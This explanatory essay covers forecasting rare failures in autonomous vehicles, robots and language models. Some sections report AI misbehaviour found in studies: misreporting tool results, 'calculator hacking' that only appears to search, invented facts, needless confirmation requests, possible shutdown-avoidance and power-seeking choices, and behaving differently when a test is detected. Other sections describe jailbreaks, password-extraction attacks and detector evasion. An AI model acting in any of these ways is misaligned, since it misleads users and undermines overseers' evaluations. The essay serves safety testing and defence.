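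The fuzzer also adapts during a run, so its later inputs aren't drawn in the same way as its earlier ones. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the library's executable statements, and a related formula predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% at 15 minutes. It actually reached 83.3%, because AFL's adaptive search had made a sudden jump that the formula didn't predict. Most of Böhme's other forecasts were within about one percentage point, so the method often works despite this bias.

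### How the definition of a kind changes the answer

Unlike a path through a program, a kind of failure has no precise definition, so the estimated missing mass depends on how the tester defines one. Suppose the 200 failures are crashes of the simulated car. If the tester recognises only two kinds, crashes on bends and crashes on straights, and both are common, the estimate is zero. If every distinct road counts as a kind and no road repeats, all 200 crashes are one-offs and the estimate is 100%. Each estimate is correct for its definition, because the next crash will almost certainly happen on a bend or a straight, and almost certainly on a new road.

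Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how quickly such estimates grow as definitions become finer. They estimate the share of real use that falls into states with too few examples in the training data. Using recordings from motion sensors worn by two people, they first defined states by activity, such as walking, which gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share rose each time, and with still finer states, about 95% of use fell into states with fewer than five examples.

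Pal and colleagues found roughly the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they take the agreement as a sign that the problem is general. The agreement is weak evidence for that, because any dataset gives a figure close to 100% if it is divided into fine enough states. The similar figures may reflect how finely they divided the two datasets.

The choice matters when a company decides whether it has collected enough driving data. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort three-second scenes from German highways into categories. They treated the question as a *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many draws it takes to get every type of coupon at least once. To represent what the data might lack, they added an imaginary category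 that makes up 1 scene in 1,000.

To be 95% confident of having seen every category, a company would need 3,853 scenes if scenes are sorted into 64 categories, 29,986 for 128 categories and 35,773 for 253. Roßberg and colleagues had 9,841 training scenes, which by this test is more than enough for 64 categories but less than a third of the number needed for 128. Using fewer categories makes a dataset look complete sooner but groups dissimilar scenes together, and Roßberg and colleagues have no reliable measure for choosing the number. Their method also requires the company to assume how common the unseen category is, whereas Good–Turing estimates this from the data.

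Safety rules have the same gap. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the SOTIF standard for automated driving requires developers to evaluate known hazardous scenarios explicitly and to show by statistical testing that unknown ones pose little risk. But *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds no objective definition that separates known from unknown scenarios, and concludes that the distinction depends on who makes it.

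A tester can avoid drawing boundaries by using similarity, but still has to choose the distance within which two failures count as similar. The tester then counts the failures that have no other failure within that distance. If there are 12 of these in a log of 200, the next failure has about a 6% chance of being unlike anything in the log. Yi (2026), in *Good—Turing for neighborhoods*, proves error bounds for a related quantity, the chance that the next observation resembles a value that has appeared exactly k times. For values seen once in a sample of 200, Yi's bounds put the typical error in the worst case between 2 and 43 percentage points.

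Whatever the definition, the log must record every occurrence. Many companies list each bug only once, which makes the estimate 100% however thorough the testing was.

### Repeated failures and changing conditions

Good–Turing also assumes that failures are independent draws from a mixture that doesn't change. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an example in which dependence makes the estimate badly wrong. Each new kind of failure appears two or three times in a row and then practically never returns. This could happen if several cars meet the same flooded street before the water drains. Almost no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero. But each kind accounts for 2.5 failures on average, so 40% of failures are the first of a new kind. More data of this sort wouldn't correct the estimate. Counting the flooded street as one incident, however many cars drove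 into it, would remove much of the problem.

Changes in the policy or its surroundings are harder to deal with. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update or change in conditions on the road may invalidate earlier experience. For example, Waymo's August 2025 software release introduced the school bus defect.

Even a successful repair can make the estimate obsolete. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a defect to a closed door that keeps users from reaching the code behind it. They argue that defects in that code add nothing to the risk, because users can't encounter them. This holds only until the first defect is repaired. Suppose the simulated car crashes on the first bend in 50 of 200 logged failures. This failure was logged more than once, so it adds nothing to the estimate. After the developer repairs it, the car gets to later bends that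 it never reached before, and it may fail there in ways the log couldn't have recorded. The company therefore has to collect new failures after each major repair and recalculate the estimate.

### Many kinds that are each very rare

Koopman's 2018 talk gives a simple reason why a developer who keeps driving, recording failures and repairing them might not eliminate nearly all of them. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. The result depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. The bottom row of the table adds the Good–Turing estimate that the developer could expect before making any repairs.

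| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Times each kind appears in testing | about 10 | 0.01 on average |
| Share of kinds that appear in testing | nearly all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | very many, if all repairs work | 1.01 million |
| Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass | close to 0% | about 99% |

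In both cases the developer records about 1,000 surprises. Repairing everything in the log makes the car safe if there are 100 kinds of surprise, but improves the rate by 1% if there are 100,000. Koopman calls this a ceiling on what testing can achieve. His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) adds that such cars will need to detect surprises as they occur to stay safe.

Before any repairs, both cars have the same failure rate, so a developer can't tell them apart by the rate alone but can by the number of one-offs. Good–Turing is therefore most useful in the situation that Koopman fears.

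His two cases are extremes, and failures can include many rare kinds without creating a ceiling. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds, and the i-th most common causes a share of failures proportional to 1/i². The missing mass is only about 5% after 200 failures and 0.5% after 20,000, so repairing every kind seen in the first 200 would remove about 95% of failures. If the shares are proportional to 1/i^1.1 instead, the missing mass is about 70% after 200 failures and still about 45% after 20,000. Whether drive-and-repair works depends on how heavy the tail is, not just on whether it exists.

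Koopman's slide introduces the heavy tail of surprises with a question mark. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports power-law tails in the random variation of how people and automated cars drive. These tails make extreme manoeuvres more common than many simulations assume, but a few very common defects could produce all of those manoeuvres, so the tails don't show how many different kinds of failure there are.

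### Whether a few kinds cause most of the harm

One reply to Koopman is that a developer only needs to repair the kinds of failure that cause most of the harm. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems. More than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. A single bug that causes a failure every five years does as much damage as 1,000 of these, if the failures are equally serious.

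Zhao and colleagues argue that a search for difficult scenarios may find many bugs that would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of operation, and that repairing them would hardly make a car safer. Ordinary driving reveals fewer bugs, but they tend to be the ones people will encounter. This is also a reason not to judge a search by how many new kinds of failure it finds, unless the tester knows how often each would occur.

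Some robotaxi failures fit this reply. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many robotaxi mishaps involve fairly common situations, such as encounters with school buses. A company with failures like these can still improve a lot by fixing the problems already in its log.

Koopman argues in his essay on edge cases that risk matters more than frequency. He compares severe crashes to a lottery jackpot. Someone who studied a million tickets would probably see no jackpot and could badly misjudge what a ticket is worth. Rarity also becomes a weaker reason to ignore a kind of failure as development goes on. Developers repair the common kinds first, so rare kinds cause a growing share of the failures that remain, even if they caused very little of the harm at the start.

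Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by the harm that an error there would cause. Good–Turing can be weighted in the same way, by dividing the total harm of the one-off failures, rather than their number, by the total number of failures. If the 12 one-offs were all scrapes with a harm of 1, the expected harm from new kinds would be 0.06 per failure. If one of them were a fatal crash with a harm of 1,000, it would be about 5. That single event would raise the estimate more than eightyfold, so a company that has not yet had a fatal crash could be very wrong about the harm still to come.

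## Forecasting language-model failures from past queries

A developer can learn about failures that haven't happened yet by measuring how close its policy came to failing. Indago's near-miss network did this for simulated cars, using their distance from the middle of the road. Language models allow a more exact measurement because they pick each word at random according to probabilities that the developer can read. The developer can therefore calculate how likely a query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the actual answer was harmless.

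In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures over far more queries than a developer can test. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions a day. The forecast works even if the evaluation set contains no failures.

### Extending a line from the highest scores

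For each query, the developer first finds p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, from −1.5 at 1% to 0.4 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. It has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to describe with a straight line than a probability.

Let S(τ) be the share of queries that score above τ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line once τ is high enough:

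log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b.

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They then forecast the highest score among n future queries as the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S(τ) to 1/n makes the left side −log n, and solving for τ gives

τ = −(log n + b)/a.

(Jones and colleagues print this formula with the sign of b reversed.)

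Suppose a = −2, b = 1 and n = 1,000,000. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the forecast score is (13.8 + 1)/2, or about 7.4. At that score, the worst query in a million would make the model fail 99.94% of the time. The same line gives the worst query in 1,000 a failure probability of 98%, so a small test would already have exposed the problem.

The forecast is more useful for a model that looks safe in a small test. In the table, the slope stays at −2 but b drops to −11.

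| Number of queries | Forecast highest score | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | −0.9 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 78% |

A developer who ran 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failures. The developer could still use the line to predict that a million queries are likely to include one that usually makes the model fail.

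The developer can also forecast the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful. This chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the queries, and it can be high even if p is low for every query.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of those queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer instead of sampling many answers.

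The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer can't treat a factor of ten as a safety margin. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

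The line's forecasts were more accurate in a smaller, more realistic test. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

They also forecast whether a model would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They asked multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the model favour the bad answer. The bell curve's error in those cases was 18 points, so the line's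 advantage was modest.

Jones and colleagues always drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so none of these experiments covers changes in the queries themselves. They suggest a developer could build an evaluation set from earlier usage or a small trial release, and hope that for many risks "historical queries are representative of future ones". They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may use a more capable model in new ways.

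### Three sources of error

The forecast can also fail even when the source of the queries stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast's error has three main parts.

*Noise* comes from having only a few high scores to fit. The highest score among 1,000 queries might be one that only one query in 10,000 reaches. The method treats it as a one-in-1,000 score, which makes the forecast too high. When the method fits ten scores, noise raises the forecast on average. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

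*Curvature* in the highest scores makes a straight-line forecast inaccurate. The forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster and faster.

The third part arises when the evaluation set lacks a *rare kind of query* that appears in deployment. Suppose the model fails 99% of the time on a kind of query that makes up one in 10,000. About 90% of evaluation sets of 1,000 queries contain none of these, so the developer fits the same line as before and forecasts a highest failure probability of 46% among 100,000 queries. Those 100,000 queries will include about ten of the rare kind, and the model will fail on most or all of them. A Good–Turing estimate could suggest how common unseen kinds are, but not how high they would score.

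Schwarzer and Niekum built a test in which this usually happens. They gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, a system prompt containing a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. Each query is an attempt to extract the password, and its score depends on the probability that the model's next word is the password. Most of the queries are moderately effective, but 0.32% contain text that an algorithm optimised against this model.

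Each password has 935 test queries, including three of the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum randomly assign 44 to the evaluation set and the other 891 to the deployment set. The evaluation set lacks the rare kind about 87% of the time, while the deployment set almost always includes it. When the evaluation set lacks it, the line describes only the ordinary queries, and its forecast is usually too low.

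Schwarzer and Niekum designed that test to make the forecast fail, but it also failed on real queries. They took the prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of 2,300 prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

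Noise tends to make forecasts too high, so forecasts that were too low for all eleven models suggest upward curvature, rare kinds of prompt, or both. The queries in Jones and colleagues' tests may have been easier to forecast because one model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instruction. Those queries probably included fewer rare kinds than prompts written by many different people would.

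### Training a model so that the forecast holds

If a model's scores on common queries reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only common queries can do well. This is the same obstacle as with two policies that produce identical logs. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore leave the forecasting method alone and change the model. Their training works as follows:

1. Take a large set of queries for each of several passwords, and split each set at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set.
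2. Fit the line to the evaluation set's highest scores and measure how far it misses the highest scores in the deployment set.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the miss, but block the parts of the adjustment that would raise a query's score.
4. Repeat with new random splits.

Blocking is necessary because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without blocking and with a fixed split, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

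They also tried the method on an agent that must cross a small grid to a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps, and the score measures how much reward the agent loses compared with the best possible route. The table shows how many times smaller the squared error became on passwords and layouts not used in training. "Calibration" corrects the forecast itself, based on its errors on the training sets.

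| Method | Password test | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for an accurate forecast | 60 | 14 |
| Training only for lower risk | less than 6 | 15 |
| Training for an accurate forecast, with calibration | 75 | 52 |
| Training only for lower risk, with calibration | less than 6 | 26 |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error makes the typical error about eight times smaller, and a 14-fold reduction about four times smaller. On the grid, training the agent to earn more reward improved the forecast just as much, unless the developer also calibrated it.

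Part of the gain comes from pushing all the high scores down and closer together, so that even a badly fitted line makes only small errors. Training lowered the highest probability of leaking the password by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a version of the password test with stricter instructions, Schwarzer and Niekum estimated the improvement without this effect and got a factor of 0.2, meaning the forecast got worse by this measure. A developer may not mind, because the model has become much safer.

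A gentler version of the training, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the stricter password test and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Most of that reduction remained after the same correction. The improvement is much smaller, but it is better evidence that training can make the highest scores follow a line.

Both versions require the developer to already have examples of the rare kind of query. The training and test passwords came with the same kinds of query, including optimised ones, and Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that they tested new sets only of the kinds used in training. The method can therefore make failures on a known but rare kind of query easier to forecast from a small sample, but it offers no assurance about kinds that nobody has collected.

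Training against a score can also make the score less informative. In the password test, the score covers only the first word of the reply, so a model could lower its score by leaking the password later instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first word. The trained models never leaked it. In the first runs on toxic prompts, however, training ruined the models' replies, so a developer also has to check that the model still answers normally.

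### Rerunning past conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tested more directly whether past queries represent future ones. In December 2025, it described "production evaluations", which rerun real conversations to anticipate how a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the full method:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information.
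2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list.
4. Count each listed kind with an automated grader, and use its rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

This is a form of replay, but it uses ordinary conversations as well as logged failures. It therefore shows how often the new model misbehaves, including on queries that the old model handled well.

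Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned and producing hateful content. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

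The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at its real conversations.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
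| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast that misreported tool results would triple was correct. For the last behaviour, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking", the forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only three.

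The reruns gave better forecasts than that simple assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average accuracy was no better by the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. The reruns were more useful when behaviour changed. The rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the reruns did better in eight of these. However, a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much.

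OpenAI's earlier method, which is closer to using a failure log, was to test each new model on difficult prompts that had made previous models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this method with rerunning past queries on the new model, checking how well each predicted whether the rate of a given kind of disallowed content would rise or fall. Across three releases and nine kinds of content, the reruns were right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. For the 13 larger changes, the reruns were right 12 times and the difficult prompts seven. Past failures evidently predict the direction of change less well than a representative sample of past queries does.

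Ordinary conversations also look less like tests than conventional evaluations do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of reruns and at least 99% of conventional evaluations as tests. A model that detects a test may behave differently, which would make the forecast misleading.

### How quickly past queries become outdated

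Changes in what users asked caused little of the error. To measure their effect, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and compared the results with those from GPT-5.2's conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the rerun and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

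Much older queries were still informative. Williams and colleagues also reran 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. In about 64% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

For ordinary chat, these results support Jones and colleagues' hope over a few months and, to some extent, over a few years. Williams and colleagues studied only part of OpenAI's traffic, leaving out business customers, conversations with attached files, and programs that call the model directly. They also warn against assuming that the method will work if models' capabilities change suddenly.

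Agents that use tools are harder to rerun. A coding agent may make hundreds of changes to files and outside systems, and letting an unreleased model repeat them could cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools. When the simulator had access to the original files and records of earlier tool use, a model shown a real run and a simulated one could pick out the real one only about half the time. But simulating the tools realistically doesn't add new tasks to the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks had revealed new kinds of failures that existing evaluations had missed.

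### Whether reruns reveal new kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. They later applied their automated search to a simulated release of that model and concluded that the search would have revealed the behaviour in advance.

Old conversations were enough to expose this new failure because users were already asking questions that would trigger it in GPT-5.1. A log of the previous model's failures would have been little help, since the behaviour was new. The evidence is limited to one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the search.

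For GPT-5.4, the researchers found no new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. They calculate that their search would probably have found any new kind that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming it detects every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

OpenAI doesn't expect the reruns to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A larger sample would help if users already send the queries that cause the failure, but old conversations won't include queries that people start to send only because the new model can do something new.

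After release, developers can also look for kinds of failure they did not list in advance. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened, then work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the macro deleted whole rows of data. The mistake became apparent only when the user complained. This method can find a new kind of failure only after it has affected somebody, and it could easily miss failures that leave users satisfied.

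### Detectors trained on past attacks

Some users look for queries that a model's developer hasn't anticipated. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Many companies screen for jailbreaks with a separate detector, which they train on past examples. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such a detector works on later attacks.

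The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023. A detector was trained on the first month and tested on the following nine. When it was set to flag one harmless query in 1,000, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% by the end of the nine months.

A company would probably see a faster decline. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combine just 76 templates with different harmful requests, and Piet and colleagues simulated how often people used each template from votes on a website that collected them. Many later attacks therefore reuse old wording. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector, but an attacker who could try different prompts against it would look for the ones it misses.

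Retraining every week almost eliminated the decline. Over the nine months, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one. Piet and colleagues needed no new human labels, because each week they trained the next version on the current detector's labels for the new queries. This worked as well as training on correct labels because the attacks changed slowly enough that the detector labelled most new variants correctly.

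The detector's own labels were less reliable when it started with only one week of human-labelled data. With three false alarms allowed per 1,000 harmless queries, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly on those labels and 95.6% when retrained monthly. The fixed detector caught 95.5%, so monthly retraining brought almost no benefit.

Piet and colleagues then tried two types of computer-generated attack that were not in the data. The retrained detector caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one type and 14% of the other. Retraining the detector on its own labels could make this worse, because it would label most of these attacks as harmless and the next version would be trained on those wrong labels.

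Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that tests whether a suspected jailbreak works on other requests, rather than whether it resembles past attacks. When a query produces a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the model answers enough of them, the monitor flags the jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks of the two unseen types. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on the main data, where it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers while flagging 1% of harmless queries. They suggest using the monitor to find new types of attack, which people could check and then add to the detector's training data.

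## Searching for failures outside the log

Testers can look for failures of any policy by testing it in conditions that the log lacks, much as Piet and colleagues' monitor checks a suspected jailbreak by trying something out instead of comparing it with past cases. Random testing and fuzzing already do this, but they need many runs when failures are rare. Other methods are designed to need few runs, or none on the real robot.

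### RoboMD and its map of successes and failures

A robot arm that reliably lifts a cube from a white table may fail when the table is black. Trying every table colour, cube size and light level on a real arm is slow, and testers may not think of them all. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, start from a limited set of labelled runs and train a second program to look for other conditions in which the arm's policy would fail. The current version, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, works as follows:

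1. *Collect runs.* The tester runs the policy under variations that experience suggests are difficult, such as new colours, sizes and lighting. Each run supplies a camera image, a short description of the change and a pass or fail label.
2. *Build a map.* A network turns the image and description into 512 numbers, called an *embedding*, which act as the run's position on a map. If two runs lie a distance d apart, the pair adds d to the training loss when their outcomes match and max(0, m − d) when they differ. Training therefore pulls matching outcomes together and pushes opposite outcomes at least m apart.
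3. *Search the map.* A reinforcement-learning program, the searcher, proposes a point. RoboMD finds the nearest logged run and uses its label, rewarding the searcher for a failure and penalising it for a success.
4. *Rank conditions.* The trained searcher favours some parts of the map over others. Comparing how strongly it favours two conditions gives an estimate of which is more likely to make the policy fail, even if neither is in the log.

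RoboMD divides the reward for a failure by one plus a penalty that grows with distance from the logged runs. If the full reward is 100 points, a failure at the same point as a logged one earns 100, and a failure with a penalty of 3 earns 25. Sagar and colleagues discourage distant points because little is known about them. A smaller deduction for proposing the same point repeatedly encourages the searcher to try other points, but the distance penalty still keeps it near conditions already tried.

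Step 3 searches without the arm or a simulator, so it takes very little compute but can't reveal anything about the policy that the labels don't already imply. RoboMD can predict whether the policy will fail under a new condition only because the map places that condition near certain logged ones. The map's measure of similarity comes partly from two networks that other researchers had trained on large collections of images and text, and those networks contain no information about this arm.

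### What RoboMD inherits from its initial runs

Sagar and colleagues first tested whether RoboMD, given one successful run and one failed run, ranked the failure as more dangerous. It did so in 81% of pairs, averaged over three simulated tasks. The best general-purpose model they tried, GPT-4o with five worked examples, did so in 54%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

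Accuracy was lower on 21 simulated variations that the searcher had not trained on. It averaged 71% over four tasks, from 61% for picking up a can to 80% for stacking blocks. On a real arm, RoboMD correctly ranked four objects by how likely they were to cause a failure, including a piece of bread that it had not trained on. That is encouraging, but if it ranked the other three correctly, a random guess at the bread's position would have been right one time in four.

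The unseen conditions were also fairly close to the seen ones. In one simulated example, the seen conditions included a red table and the unseen one was a black table. The black table was a new configuration, but table colour was already among the variations in the initial set. None of these tests leaves a whole kind of variation, such as lighting, out of the initial runs to check whether RoboMD can still predict the failures that variation causes.

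Sagar and colleagues also checked whether the map changes smoothly. They dimmed a red light in five steps, and each step moved the embedding further from its starting point. The largest jump came between the second and third light levels, where the policy went from failing to succeeding. This supports using nearby runs as a guide when the condition is a quantity like brightness. The support is weaker for a condition like a transparent object, which has no natural place on a scale of logged objects. If the nearest logged run happened to be a success with a shiny can, RoboMD would steer the searcher away from the transparent object.

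RoboMD does provide a warning in such cases, because a prediction is less trustworthy the farther its condition is from the nearest logged run. A tester could use this distance in the opposite way from the searcher, by choosing the most distant conditions for real runs.

The strongest evidence for RoboMD is that it helps choose which known failures to repair. In the slides for their ICLR talk, Sagar and colleagues report that retraining a lifting policy on the three failures RoboMD ranked highest raised its accuracy across the variations from 68% to 93%. Retraining on three failures chosen without RoboMD raised it to 75%, and retraining on all the known failures, with seven times as much data, raised it to 85%. This was one policy on one task, but it suggests that a good ranking can greatly reduce the data needed for retraining, even if it reveals no new kind of failure.

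### Real runs where the simulator predicts success

A simulator can supply thousands of failures cheaply, but it leaves out some of what goes wrong on real hardware. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, therefore save their real runs for the conditions that the simulator considers safe. Their method has three stages:

1. Run the policy in simulation across the whole range of settings, with and without random disturbances, and mark where it fails.
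2. Choose a first batch of real runs outside the marked region. They should be spread out and should take the robot through a wide range of positions or movements. Fit a *Gaussian process*, a model that estimates the risk at a new point from measurements at nearby points, to the simulated and real results together.
3. Divide the region that the model now considers safe into clusters, and run the robot at the cluster centre farthest from all previous real runs. Refit the model and repeat.

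Each run in the third stage either supports the prediction that a region is safe or reveals a failure that the model missed. Indago and the search by Uesato and colleagues instead test the policy where the predictor forecasts failure.

Parashar and colleagues tested the method on an arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The simulator contained the block and a round pusher but no arm, so it ignored the limits of the arm's reach. They simulated 900 starting positions at each level of disturbance and then made 20 real runs. They also tested the method on a small racing car that followed a winding path at a set speed. Its simulator ignored sideways slip, which matters more at high speed. They made 30 real runs with the car. For each robot, they checked the predictions on 20 further real runs with random settings.

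| Test | Simulation only | Simulation and real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Block: failures predicted | 11% | 89% |
| Block: successes predicted | 91% | 82% |
| Car: failures predicted | 36% | 100% |
| Car: successes predicted | 100% | 100% |

The block percentages correspond to nine failures. The simulator alone predicted one of them, and the full method predicted eight. With so few failures, the full method's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%, but the improvement is too large to be luck. Any 20 real runs would probably have produced part of that improvement. Parashar and colleagues did not compare their chosen runs with randomly chosen ones, so the tests don't show how much the selection contributed.

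No simulated run could have failed because of the arm's reach or the car's slip, so the causes of these failures were new relative to the simulated record. The failures were less surprising to the researchers, who already knew that this type of car slips at high speed but did not know at what speed the slip would start to matter.

The method also relies on several choices by the user. Each test varied only two settings, and the block always started at the same angle. The user also defines the risk score and the failure threshold. For the car, the score was 20 times the average distance from the path, plus the largest distance from the path, plus 10 times the smallest distance from the goal, and a score of 11.5 or more counted as a failure. Because the score measured only distances, a car that stayed on the path but damaged its tyres would have passed.

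### Training an adversary

*Adaptive stress testing* works without recorded failures. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to make a simulated system fail. The adversary controls the *disturbances*, anything random in the system's surroundings, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. Corso and Kochenderfer's adversaries work in much the same way.

An adversary with enough control can nearly always cause a failure, for example by swerving an oncoming car into the lane at the last moment. To find more relevant failures, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. The adversary's reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. At the end, the adversary gets a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty that grows with how far the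 system was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one collision requires three unusual movements, each with a probability of 0.1, and another requires a single swerve with a probability of 0.0001. The step rewards add up to −6.9 for the first collision and −9.2 for the second, so the adversary learns to prefer the first, which is ten times as likely.

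Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They started from 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and let the adversary choose how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The adversary caused a near mid-air collision in 18 encounters, whereas random sampling with the same computing time found none. For the other 82, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

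With three aircraft, the adversary succeeded in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages about which should climb, and the system told them all to follow the same vertical rate, so following the instruction didn't separate them. The search found this flaw without any record of it, but the ACAS X developers already knew about it, so whether a failure counts as new depends on whose record the tester compares it with.

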